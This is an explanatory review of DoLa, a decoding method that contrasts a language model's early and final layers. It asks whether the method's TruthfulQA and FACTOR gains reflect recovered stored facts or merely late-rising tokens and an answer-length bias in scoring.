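# Does contrasting a language model's layers recover facts it has stored, or only favour tokens that rise late?

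## How layers are read and contrasted, and the two explanations

Layer contrast is a way of choosing a language model's next word. The model computes each prediction in a series of steps, called layers, and ordinary text generation uses only the last layer's prediction. Layer contrast also takes a provisional prediction from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability grew between that layer and the last. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. The method needs no retraining and no outside source of facts.

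Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa made models more truthful. They attributed this to late layers adding factual knowledge, which the comparison with an earlier layer brings out. A more modest explanation is that DoLa favours any token that rises late, whether or not it is correct, and does well on a test when the true answers happen to rise late.

### From text to a prediction

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model splits it differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each run of the model produces one token, which the software appends to the text before running the model again.

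Inside the model every token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the layers revise one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. If u_k stands for everything that layer k adds, the state after layer k is

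h_k = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k

where h_0 is the vector the token started with. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe this running state (the "residual stream") as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. They also note that feed-forward blocks often do the work of retrieving facts.

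After the last layer, the model rescales the state and multiplies it by an output matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(x) = exp(logit of x) / sum of exp(logit of y) over all tokens y

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits. This makes layer contrast easy to analyse.

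### Reading an early layer

Since all layers add to one vector, a researcher can apply the model's output matrix before the last layer has run. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the state after layer k, rescales it, multiplies it by the output matrix and applies softmax, as though the remaining layers had added nothing. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the resulting predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one as k increases.

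Training rewards only the final prediction, however, so the output matrix may not suit the earlier states. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured this mismatch in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once at the final layer and once for the logit lens at each earlier layer, and calculated how far apart the averages were. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the discrepancy was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. A logit lens reading of an early layer can therefore overrate some tokens and underrate others regardless of what the text is about. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the one the model had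 just read.

Belrose and colleagues traced the logit lens's problems to two sources. Later layers may add a roughly constant amount to every state, and the lens omits this amount. The way states encode information also drifts from layer to layer, often changing sharply at the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) likewise explains that the logit lens assumes all layers use the same coordinates, so its early readings are uninterpretable where the coordinates differ.

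In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared average probabilities in one model, Pythia-6.9B, and found that the logit lens gives very frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. The token it ranks first in those layers is usually not among the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues do not take this as a sign that early layers favour rare words. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a poor decoding will usually rank one of them first.

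Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction before the output step. For each layer k, they fit a matrix A_k and a vector b_k while keeping the model frozen, and decode A_k h_k + b_k instead of h_k. They train A_k and b_k to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, averaged over many texts. The training uses no correct answers, which matters for studying stored facts because a correction trained on correct answers could learn facts the model lacks. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. Using it, Gupta and colleagues found that the average probabilities of frequent tokens match those of the final layer, and that early readings are mostly very common words.

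The tuned lens also has weaknesses. Barez and colleagues point out that a correction trained to imitate the final output may hide intermediate steps of the computation. They add that both lenses are correlational, because they show what one can decode from a state, which may differ from what later layers use. Belrose and colleagues partly answer the second objection. When they removed the directions in the running state that most affected the tuned lens, the model's output also tended to change a lot. Even an accurate reading is provisional. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

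DoLa uses the raw reading, applying the model's output step directly to early states. Chuang and colleagues justify this by arguing that states change gradually from layer to layer, which is why earlier researchers could get useful predictions from middle layers without special training. This argument reasonably supports relying on a middle layer's top-ranked tokens, but it gives weaker support for relying on the exact probabilities, which layer contrast divides by.

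### The score and the plausibility mask

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compared a large model with a small one and favoured the tokens that the large model rated higher than the small one did. Layer contrast adapts this method by replacing the small model with an early layer of the large one.

Write q_N(x) for the probability of token x at the final layer N, and q_M(x) for its probability at the early layer M, which DoLa selects afresh for each token. The score of x is

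S(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

With natural logarithms, a token scores 0 if its probability stayed the same, about 0.69 if it doubled, and below 0 if it fell. A second softmax turns these scores into new probabilities, each proportional to q_N(x) / q_M(x).

This score would be useless on its own, because it fails in two ways that Li and colleagues had already found with their pair of models. First, it can be too high for a token that makes no sense. After one of their prompts, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio between the two was high enough to give "NetMessage" a better score than any sensible continuation. Second, the score can be too low for an easy token. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the correct completion scored almost nothing.

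The plausibility mask deals with both cases. It admits a token only if

q_N(x) ≥ 0.1 × (the highest probability of any token at the final layer)

and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. "NetMessage" drops out, and "orn" wins because no other token reaches a tenth of its probability.

The mask removes every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. Layer contrast therefore cannot recover a right answer below that threshold, however steeply its probability has risen across the layers. If the top token has more than 10/11 of the total probability (about 0.91), no other token can pass the mask, so contrast cannot correct an error made with that much confidence. It can only reorder tokens that already have a fairly high probability in the final layer.

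Within that shortlist, the early layer's reading can easily determine the outcome, even though it is the less trustworthy of the two. Two tokens that both pass the mask can differ in log q_N by at most log 10, or about 2.3. Differences in log q_M have no such limit, because the mask does not depend on the early layer. A token with an early probability of one in a million has almost 14 added to its score.

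### What the score rewards

Suppose that A is the right answer to a question, B is a wrong one, and both pass the mask. Let g stand for the gap between them at a given layer, measured in log-probability:

g_N = log q_N(A) − log q_N(B)

g_M = log q_M(A) − log q_M(B)

A positive gap means that the layer favours the right answer. Ordinary decoding prefers A when g_N is above zero. Layer contrast prefers A when S(A) exceeds S(B), and the difference between the scores is

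S(A) − S(B) = [log q_N(A) − log q_M(A)] − [log q_N(B) − log q_M(B)]

Grouping the final-layer terms and the early-layer terms gives

S(A) − S(B) = g_N − g_M

Contrast thus picks the right answer, A, if A's score rose relative to B's between the early layer and the final layer, and picks B if it fell. When the final layer wrongly scores B higher, contrast corrects the error only if B's lead was larger in the early layer. When the final layer rightly scores A higher, contrast spoils the answer if A's lead was larger in the early layer.

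Under the logit lens, each gap is a difference between two logits, and each logit is the dot product of the running state and one row of the output matrix. If we ignore the rescaling step, this movement, g_N − g_M, is the amount that the layers after M added to A's lead over B. Ordinary decoding uses the sum of all the layers' contributions, while contrast ranks the shortlist using only the contributions of the layers after M.

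The formula has no term for truth. For example, suppose a model must name the capital of Washington State, each candidate city is a single token, and only these tokens pass the mask.

| Candidate | Final layer | Early layer | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 |

Ordinary decoding outputs Seattle, the larger and more famous city. Olympia's probability has grown fifteenfold while Seattle's has barely changed, so contrast gives Olympia, the correct answer. After the second softmax, Olympia has a probability of 0.93.

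Suppose the question were instead about the capital of Australia, with Canberra given Seattle's numbers and Sydney given Olympia's. Ordinary decoding would give the right answer, Canberra, but contrast would give Sydney, again with a probability of 0.93.

Contrast can select a wrong answer even when the final layer strongly favours the right one. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the right answer has a probability of 0.80 in both layers, while a wrong one rises from 0.01 to 0.09. The wrong answer just passes the mask and scores 2.2, against 0 for the right answer. Contrast therefore selects the wrong answer, although the final layer gives the right one almost nine times the probability.

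Errors in reading the early layer directly affect these comparisons. If the logit lens showed Olympia at 0.02 in the early layer when a better lens would show 0.20, correcting the error would shrink Olympia's lead in score over Seattle from 2.6 to 0.3. Part of an apparent late rise may therefore come from how the early layer is decoded rather than from a change in what the model had computed.

### The stored-fact and late-shift explanations

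Chuang and colleagues illustrate their method with the same two cities. In their figure, Seattle stays likely at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically, while Olympia becomes more likely as higher layers add factual knowledge. This is the stored-fact explanation, that layer contrast brings out facts the model holds but fails to state. It rests on earlier findings that lower layers carry more information about grammar and later ones more about meaning, and that facts are stored in particular layers. If early layers supply what merely sounds right and later ones add what the model has learned about the world, subtracting an early layer from a later one should leave that knowledge.

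According to the late-shift explanation, the score only favours tokens that rise in late layers, whatever the cause. Retrieving a fact is one of many things that can cause such a rise.

The arithmetic is the same under both explanations, but they differ on the empirical question of whether a late rise reliably indicates the right answer. The stored-fact explanation requires this to hold among the few tokens that pass the mask. That is a stronger requirement than later layers dealing with meaning, which would not by itself favour Canberra over Sydney, since both are Australian cities.

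*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examines the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small and concludes that it mostly amplifies or suppresses candidates already present in the running state, rather than retrieving facts. Balogh gave the model 160 factual sentences to complete and checked what the block's main group of neurons would predict without the rest of the network. The right token reached the top ten in only 18 cases, mostly where the context left little choice, as with "300,000 km per" and "second". He then switched off the neurons in that block that an earlier method had identified as storing facts, and the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. These results make the late-shift view only somewhat more plausible, because GPT-2 Small has just twelve layers and Balogh accepts evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle of a network do promote right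 answers. Contrast with a sufficiently early layer would capture their contribution too.

The two explanations differ most clearly when stored facts are tested separately from facts the model lacks. A fact counts as stored here if the model gets it right when asked in other ways, even if it fails on the question at hand. For stored facts, the stored-fact explanation predicts that the right answer will usually gain on its competitors in the late layers. Contrast should then correct many errors and spoil few right answers. Under the late-shift explanation, contrast can also correct errors, but it should do damage wherever the right answer settled early and a competitor caught up. Whether contrast helps overall would then depend on the choice of questions. If a test's wrong answers are familiar phrases, likely from the first layers onwards, contrast would raise the score under either explanation,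 so a higher score on such a test cannot decide between them.

For unknown facts, the stored-fact explanation predicts no benefit, because the model has no stored fact to recover. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model picked up in training. The late-shift explanation implies that contrast still changes answers much as it does for known facts, since the score depends on a token's rise across layers and not on whether the model knows the fact. The new answers would be no more likely to be true than the ones they replace, and could be less likely if the model's original guesses were better than chance.

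Wrong answers that rise late are the hardest case for the stored-fact explanation, but only when the model has also stored the right answer. If the model has learned a falsehood instead, its late layers may well retrieve it, and contrast would then bring out stored information that is untrue. The stored-fact explanation requires late-rising wrong answers to be rare when the model has stored the right one. The late-shift explanation gives no reason to expect this, and predicts that contrast will promote a late-rising wrong answer as readily as it promoted Olympia.

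## The DoLa experiments on LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. They argued that a model trained to predict the next word can still give some probability to sentences that contradict the facts in its training data, and may rely on familiar patterns of language instead of recalling those facts. In their view, subtracting a lower layer's prediction should weaken these patterns. This assumes that factual knowledge tends to sit in the higher layers, a premise they listed as a finding on a conference poster.

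Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), presents the same experiments but defines DoLa's purpose more precisely. It separates errors that contradict a document in the prompt from errors caused by knowledge that is missing from the model's parameters or only weakly encoded there. DoLa addresses part of the second group, the cases where the model has learned the fact but ordinary decoding outputs a "premature" guess based on linguistic patterns. When explaining why DoLa does not suit errors about a supplied document, Chuang also states the method's assumption that factual knowledge and linguistic patterns occupy different layers.

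### Where earlier studies located facts

The 2023 paper supports this assumption with two studies of where models keep facts, and they disagree about the place.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the right answer by raising its activity from zero to its normal level and adding up the effect on the answer's probability. They kept only the neurons that mattered across many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Most of these neurons were in the topmost layers. Setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%.

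Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that predicts the next token, as LLaMA does. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model usually stopped giving the right answer. Then they ran the noisy prompt again while restoring one internal state from the undisturbed run. If the answer came back, that state had carried the information. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the recovery at that position. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in high layers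 copies them to the end of the prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing on Google's Gemma-2-2B and used the results to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing facts.

To support DoLa, Chuang and colleagues cite the GPT-2 study for the narrower point that researchers can change a fact by editing particular layers. They later note that research has highlighted the middle layers as well as the topmost ones. The GPT-2 study locates facts in the middle of the network, which does not fit a general claim that facts sit near the top. This is only a limited problem for DoLa, because DoLa reads only the last position in the text, where the model predicts the next token. Layer contrast therefore depends on the layer at which the fact reaches that position.

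Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how facts reach the predicted position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject, a few layers at a time. Blocking the middle-to-upper layers cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%. By that depth, early feed-forward blocks had encoded related words in the subject's state, and attention in the upper layers then extracted the one that answered the prompt. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. A fact stored in early layers can therefore arrive late at the predicted position, as layer contrast requires.

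This is probably the best support for the stored-fact explanation in the earlier literature, but it covers only half of the question, because Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models completed correctly. They also found that close to half of the fifty top-ranked tokens in the subject's state were words connected with the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "football" and "career". The state for Australia presumably ranks both Sydney and Canberra highly, so if attention wrongly picked out Sydney, Sydney would rise just as late as Canberra would.

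The other half of the assumption, that grammar sits lower than facts, has weaker support. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the neuron-finding method of Dai and colleagues to find which neurons make BERT choose "this" or "these" to match a noun. One neuron for singular and one for plural accounted for most of the pattern, and both were in the top three of the twelve layers. Grammar neurons in general were in the same topmost layers as fact neurons. If LLaMA works the same way, subtracting an early layer leaves grammatical processing from later layers in the score along with the facts. BERT is a small model of a different kind, so these results are weak evidence about LLaMA, but so are the fact neurons that Chuang and colleagues cite. Niu and colleagues also doubt that such neurons hold knowledge at all, because switching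 them off reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices.

### How DoLa chooses a layer for one token

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers. Chuang and colleagues also count a layer 0, which is the vector the model looks up for a token before any layer has run. They split the layers into a lower group, 0 to 15, and an upper group, 16 to 31, and used only the even-numbered ones. They split the larger models, which have 40 to 80 layers, into two to four groups. For each test they tried every group on held-out data and kept the best, so they had already chosen the rough depth of the early layer before DoLa started.

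For each token, the software runs the model once and applies the output matrix to every candidate layer. It then measures how far each candidate's prediction lies from the final layer's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With q_N for the final layer's probabilities and q_j for those at candidate layer j, it first takes the average of the two:

m(x) = ½ × [q_N(x) + q_j(x)]

The divergence is the average distance of the two predictions from this midpoint:

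JSD = ½ × sum of q_N(x) log[q_N(x) / m(x)] + ½ × sum of q_j(x) log[q_j(x) / m(x)]

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. DoLa takes the candidate with the largest divergence as its early layer M, then applies the mask and the contrast score as before. All this increases the time per token by 1% to 8%.

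The question about Washington State's capital can serve as an illustration, again with invented figures and with all other tokens lumped together.

| Token | Final layer | Layer 16 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Divergence from final layer | – | 0.113 | 0.003 |

DoLa picks layer 16, and contrasting it with the final layer then favours Olympia. DoLa uses the layer that diverges most from the final one on the reasoning that the model must have changed its prediction a great deal after that layer, and so has had more chance to add factual knowledge. But the divergence measures only the size of the change, so swapping the labels "Seattle" and "Olympia" in the table would leave both divergences unchanged. About a third of the divergence at layer 16 comes from tokens other than the two cities,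 which don't affect the choice between them.

The tuned-lens study found that the logit lens decodes many early layers badly. These errors also make a layer look far from the final one, whether or not the model's prediction has changed. Choosing the most distant layer therefore tends to select one whose probabilities are least reliable, and DoLa divides by those probabilities.

### Which tokens change late

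To motivate the method, Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The model's answer, Wole Soyinka in 1986, was correct. At every token of the answer, they recorded the divergence between the final layer and each even-numbered early layer. The table gives the values from Chuang's thesis for five of these tokens. The values are scaled, so only comparisons between them matter.

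| Layer | "So" (in Soyinka) | "was" | "Nobel" | "9" (in 1986) | "6" (in 1986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.81 | 9.80 | 10.34 | 19.44 | 15.85 |
| 20 | 12.99 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 19.57 | 19.45 |
| 24 | 10.01 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 23.84 | 21.31 |
| 28 | 0.42 | 3.65 | 0.04 | 12.40 | 16.86 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 6.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 7.56 |

DoLa reports that the model's predictions for names and dates keep changing in the upper layers, while its predictions for function words and words copied from the question, such as "Nobel", settle around the middle layers. The last digit of the year fits the paper's account well, because it separates 1986 from 1985 and its prediction is still changing at layer 30.

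Other entries fit less well. The "9" follows "Nobel Prize, in 1", and since the first Nobel Prizes date from 1901, no other digit is possible. Choosing it takes no knowledge of Soyinka, yet at layer 24 it has the largest divergence of any token in the answer. The prediction for "was", a function word, is nearly settled by layer 24 but then moves away, and at layer 30 it is further from its final form than the prediction for any part of Soyinka's name. Late change evidently happens at tokens that need very little knowledge as well as at tokens that carry the fact.

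A larger measurement used CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. Chuang and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B about 3,250 examples and recorded which earlier layer's prediction for each next token differed most from the final layer's. This was layer 0 for 75.55% of tokens outside names, but for only 35.56% of tokens in names. It was an upper layer (16 or above) for about 22% of tokens outside names and about 59% of those in names. The most common upper layer was layer 30, with 12.98% of tokens outside names and 25.40% of those in names.

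The large difference supports the claim that LLaMA's predictions change later at names, but it does not establish that they change towards the truth. The model read the real text throughout, and the measurement doesn't take into account whether its final prediction matched the next word. The authors acknowledge that LLaMA may be predicting a name where the text has an ordinary word, or the reverse, which adds noise. A name in a news story is also harder to guess than "of" or "the". Gupta and colleagues found that very common words dominate early predictions even when a tuned lens corrects the reading, so most names, including wrong ones, would probably emerge late. Evidence for the stored-fact explanation would require comparing right names with plausible wrong names at the same position.

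### Scores on FACTOR

Each item in FACTOR, a factuality test, gives the model a passage and four possible continuations, one of which is true. An item counts as correct if the true continuation gets the highest probability, so guessing would score 25%. One part of the test uses news articles and the other uses Wikipedia. Chuang and colleagues chose the group of candidate layers on one part and applied it to the other.

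They also ran two controls. One picked the early layer at random. The other used a single fixed layer for every token, and they again chose that layer on one part and tested it on the other. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on News, then on Wiki.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Random layers | Fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 / 58.6 | 62.0 / 62.2 | 60.0 / 59.6 | 62.5 / 62.7 |
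| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 / 62.6 | 62.5 / 66.2 | 53.8 / 54.8 | 63.6 / 65.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 / 69.5 | 65.4 / 70.3 | 61.4 / 66.1 | 66.2 / 71.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 / 72.2 | 66.2 / 72.4 | 62.1 / 67.2 | 67.5 / 73.5 |

DoLa improved on ordinary decoding in all eight comparisons. LLaMA-7B gained 3.7 points on News and 3.6 on Wiki, while the gains for the larger models ranged from 0.2 to 3.6. The paper's summary, an improvement of 2 to 4%, is generous, because four of the eight gains are below two points. The smallest, 0.2 and 0.8, could easily be chance, but the whole effect is unlikely to be noise, since all eight comparisons showed gains. DoLa also did better in five of six comparisons with the older method, which contrasts a large model with a small one.

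Some of the effect may come from the mask. A score of minus infinity would rule out any continuation with even one masked token, so for this test Chuang and colleagues gave masked tokens −1000 instead. A continuation's other tokens still can't normally offset a penalty that large. If the true continuation has no masked tokens and the others have one each, the true one will score highest almost regardless of what the early layer contains.

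The random-layer control helps separate the two effects because it changes the choice of layer while keeping the rest of the method. On Wiki with LLaMA-13B, random layers scored 54.8 and DoLa 66.2. This 11-point difference means that the early layer matters a great deal and that the mask cannot be determining the result on every item. Compared with ordinary decoding, random layers lowered scores by 1.5 to 7.8 points at 13B and above, but at 7B they raised scores by 1.7 points on News and 1.0 on Wiki. Both the paper and the thesis describe random layers as worse than ordinary decoding, which is therefore true only at 13B and above.

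Chuang and colleagues take the result with random layers as proof that DoLa's way of choosing layers is essential. The fixed-layer result is evidence against this, because using one early layer for every token did better than DoLa in seven of the eight comparisons. The fixed layers were very low, mostly layer 2 or layer 4. Random layers may therefore do worse because the layer changes from token to token. Continuations' total scores are hard to compare if some tokens are scored against layer 2 and others against layer 30. On FACTOR, at least, DoLa does not need to find the layer at which each fact enters the prediction.

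The paper prefers DoLa to contrasting with a fixed layer because the best fixed layer varies with the data. On two random samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best layer was 10 for one and 2 for the other. DoLa scored well on both without a search through every layer. This is a good practical reason to use DoLa, but it doesn't establish what the contrast adds.

### Low layers for FACTOR, high layers for TruthfulQA

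On FACTOR, every LLaMA model did best with the lowest group of candidate layers, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every model did best with the highest. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers. TruthfulQA's answers are short and consist largely of the words that make them true or false. FACTOR's continuations are long sentences with many ordinary words. The model settles these words in its early layers, and they do not need contrast with a high layer.

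Contrasting the final layer with a high early layer can erase a preference that both layers share. Suppose the next word is almost certainly an article, and both layers give "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.1. Both words pass the mask and score 0, so contrast makes them equally probable and discards the model's sensible preference for "the". This can happen many times in a long sentence. A low layer usually doesn't favour "the" yet, so subtracting it leaves the preference largely intact. This explains why high layers would do badly on FACTOR, but it holds whatever the late layers do with facts, so it fits both explanations equally well.

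Contrasting with low layers also changes what the contrast can remove. In the Nobel Prize example, layer 0 has the largest divergence in the lower group at every token, apart from one tie with layer 2. On CoNLL-2003, when the most distant layer was in the lower half of the network, it was layer 0 in 87% of cases for names and 97% for other tokens. So with the lower group, DoLa probably mostly contrasts the final prediction with a layer that has done no processing. The score then reflects nearly everything the network computes, including grammar and topic as well as facts. A fact that arrives late would still raise the right answer's score, and so would a contribution from the middle layers where Meng and colleagues located facts. But it is hard to attribute an improvement here to removing the lower layers' linguistic knowledge, since most of that knowledge stays in the score.

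The results on GSM8K's mathematics problems support the same conclusion. DoLa again did best with the lowest group of layers. The three larger models solved one to three percentage points more of the problems, while LLaMA-7B solved slightly fewer. The authors suggest that contrast with the low layers strengthens reasoning because those layers lack the ability to reason. That may be right, but calculation involves little recall of stored facts, so the gains suggest that contrast more generally strengthens whatever the later layers contribute.

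TruthfulQA should suit the stored-fact explanation better, because DoLa did better on it with the upper layers, where Chuang and colleagues expect facts to appear. But in the fixed-layer control for LLaMA-7B, the best layer was layer 30, and it gave higher multiple-choice scores than DoLa itself. Contrasting with layer 30 gives tokens credit only for what they gain in the last two layers. In the Nobel Prize example, most of Soyinka's name and three of the four digits of the year had already settled by then, so this contrast would have given them almost no credit. The stored-fact explanation fits this result only if true answers to TruthfulQA's questions tend to gain on the misconceptions in those two layers, which Chuang and colleagues did not measure.

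Contrasting with layer 0 alone also produced most of DoLa's multiple-choice gain for LLaMA-7B. Layers 0 and 30 are at opposite ends of the candidate range. The model has retrieved nothing at layer 0 and nearly everything by layer 30. If the gain depended on picking out facts as they enter the prediction, contrasting with these two layers should have given very different results.

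## How the TruthfulQA multiple-choice gains were scored

Layers as different as 0 and 30 may have given similar gains partly because of how Chuang and colleagues scored the answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each has between 3 and 25 reference answers, some true and some false, according to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). In the multiple-choice version, the software places each reference answer after the question and adds up the scores of its tokens. The improvement of 12 to 17 points in the DoLa paper's abstract comes from a different version of the test, in which the models write their own answers.

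### MC1, MC2 and MC3

The test has three measures. One of them, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the single true answer has a higher total than every false one. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) gives the number of options as four or five, so guessing would score between 20 and 25%.

MC2 and MC3 use all the reference answers and average over the questions. If s(a) is the total score of answer a, then for each question

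MC2 = sum of exp(s(a)) over the true answers / sum of exp(s(a)) over all answers

MC3 is the fraction of true answers that outscore every false one, as *CHAIR* (2025) defines it.

Suppose a question has two true answers, with totals of −4 and −7, and one false answer with a total of −5. MC3 is then 0.5 and MC2 is 0.74. Multiplying every total by ten keeps the order the same, so MC1 and MC3 don't change, but MC2 rises to almost 1. *CHAIR* multiplies its scores by 300 before calculating MC2. A change of scale can therefore raise MC2 without improving the ranking.

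The table gives the DoLa paper's results as MC1 / MC2 / MC3, in percent. The embedding-layer control always contrasts with layer 0. For the fixed-layer control, Chuang and colleagues used half the questions to choose the layer and tested it on the other half.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Embedding layer | Fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 / 40.6 / 19.2 | 32.2 / 63.8 / 32.1 | 31.6 / 61.7 / 30.1 | 34.5 / 68.3 / 40.0 |
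| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 / 43.3 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 64.9 / 34.8 | 28.5 / 62.3 / 30.2 | 33.0 / 66.9 / 38.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 30.5 / 62.3 / 34.0 | 31.4 / 61.1 / 31.1 | 27.9 / 61.9 / 33.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 / 46.9 / 22.7 | 31.1 / 64.6 / 34.3 | 31.0 / 63.6 / 31.2 | 29.3 / 63.7 / 35.7 |

DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points and MC3 by 10 to 14. The older method of contrasting two models changed MC2 by at most 2.3 points in either direction. DoLa raised MC1 substantially only at 7B, by 6.6 points, or about 54 questions. At the three larger sizes, it got roughly five more questions right, ten fewer, and two more. Differences that small could easily be chance.

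Chuang and colleagues attribute the fall at 33B to MC1 being a "winner takes all" measure, and regard MC2 and MC3 as more stable because they take every answer into account. This is a reasonable point about noise, but MC2 also depends most on a scoring choice they made.

### The missing softmax

DoLa normally ends with a second softmax. Chuang and colleagues left this step out only for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where they added up the raw scores instead. They explain in an appendix that they found this gave better results. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B scores 31.9 on MC1, 52.2 on MC2 and 28.2 on MC3. MC1 hardly changes, but the gain shrinks from 23.2 points to 11.6 on MC2 and from 12.9 to 9.0 on MC3.

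A little algebra explains why the step matters. The softmax gives token x the log-probability

log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

where S(x) is the contrast score and Z is the sum of q_N(y) / q_M(y) over all tokens y that pass the mask. At any one position log Z is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't affect which token ranks first. But whole answers differ in length, and a longer answer has more of these terms to subtract. With the softmax no token can score above zero, so each further token lowers an answer's total or leaves it where it was. Ordinary decoding has the same property. Without the softmax, any token whose probability has risen adds to the total.

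Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, reran DoLa and identified this as a length bias. They report that the raw scores are all positive, so an answer with more tokens gets a higher total. Positive scores aren't guaranteed, since a token whose probability fell between the early layer and the final one scores below zero. But most tokens in a sensible answer plausibly do score above zero, because an early layer usually gives them very little probability.

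Here is an example with invented scores, in which log Z is 3 at every position.

| | False answer, three tokens | True answer, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast score per token | 2 | 1 |
| Total without softmax | 6 | 8 |
| Amount the softmax subtracts | 9 | 24 |
| Total with softmax | −3 | −16 |

Without the softmax, the true answer scores higher, and MC2 is 0.88 if these are the only two answers. But the true answer's tokens rose less than the false answer's, and it scores higher only because it has more of them. With the softmax, the false answer scores much higher and MC2 falls to nearly zero. If the long answer had been the false one, leaving out the softmax would have lowered MC2 instead.

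Da Silva and colleagues then tested whether answer length alone could raise the scores. They took LLaMA-7B's ordinary final-layer logits, with no early layer involved, and subtracted the smallest from all of them so that none was negative. They added 20 to each, the constant that helped most, and summed the results over each answer's tokens without a softmax. The constant adds 100 points more to an eight-token answer's total than to a three-token answer's.

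| Scoring | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary logits plus 20, no softmax | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |
| DoLa, no softmax | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| DoLa with softmax, mask off | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| DoLa with softmax, mask of 0.1 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 19.3 |

A bonus for answer length, without contrasting layers, scored within 0.3 points of the tested version of DoLa without softmax on every measure. It also raised MC2 on all ten models tested. True answers in TruthfulQA evidently tend to be longer. Ordinary decoding is therefore a weak baseline here, because summing log-probabilities penalises long answers, and a method can beat it just by weakening that penalty.

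The experiment shows that length is enough to produce gains of this size. It doesn't show that DoLa improved on the same questions, which would require comparing results question by question. The match may also be closer than it should be, because Da Silva and colleagues' run of DoLa without softmax may have contrasted mostly with layer 0, although they list the upper half of the layers for it. Their figures for that run are about two points below the original on MC2 and MC3, but within 0.1 of the original embedding-layer control on all three measures.

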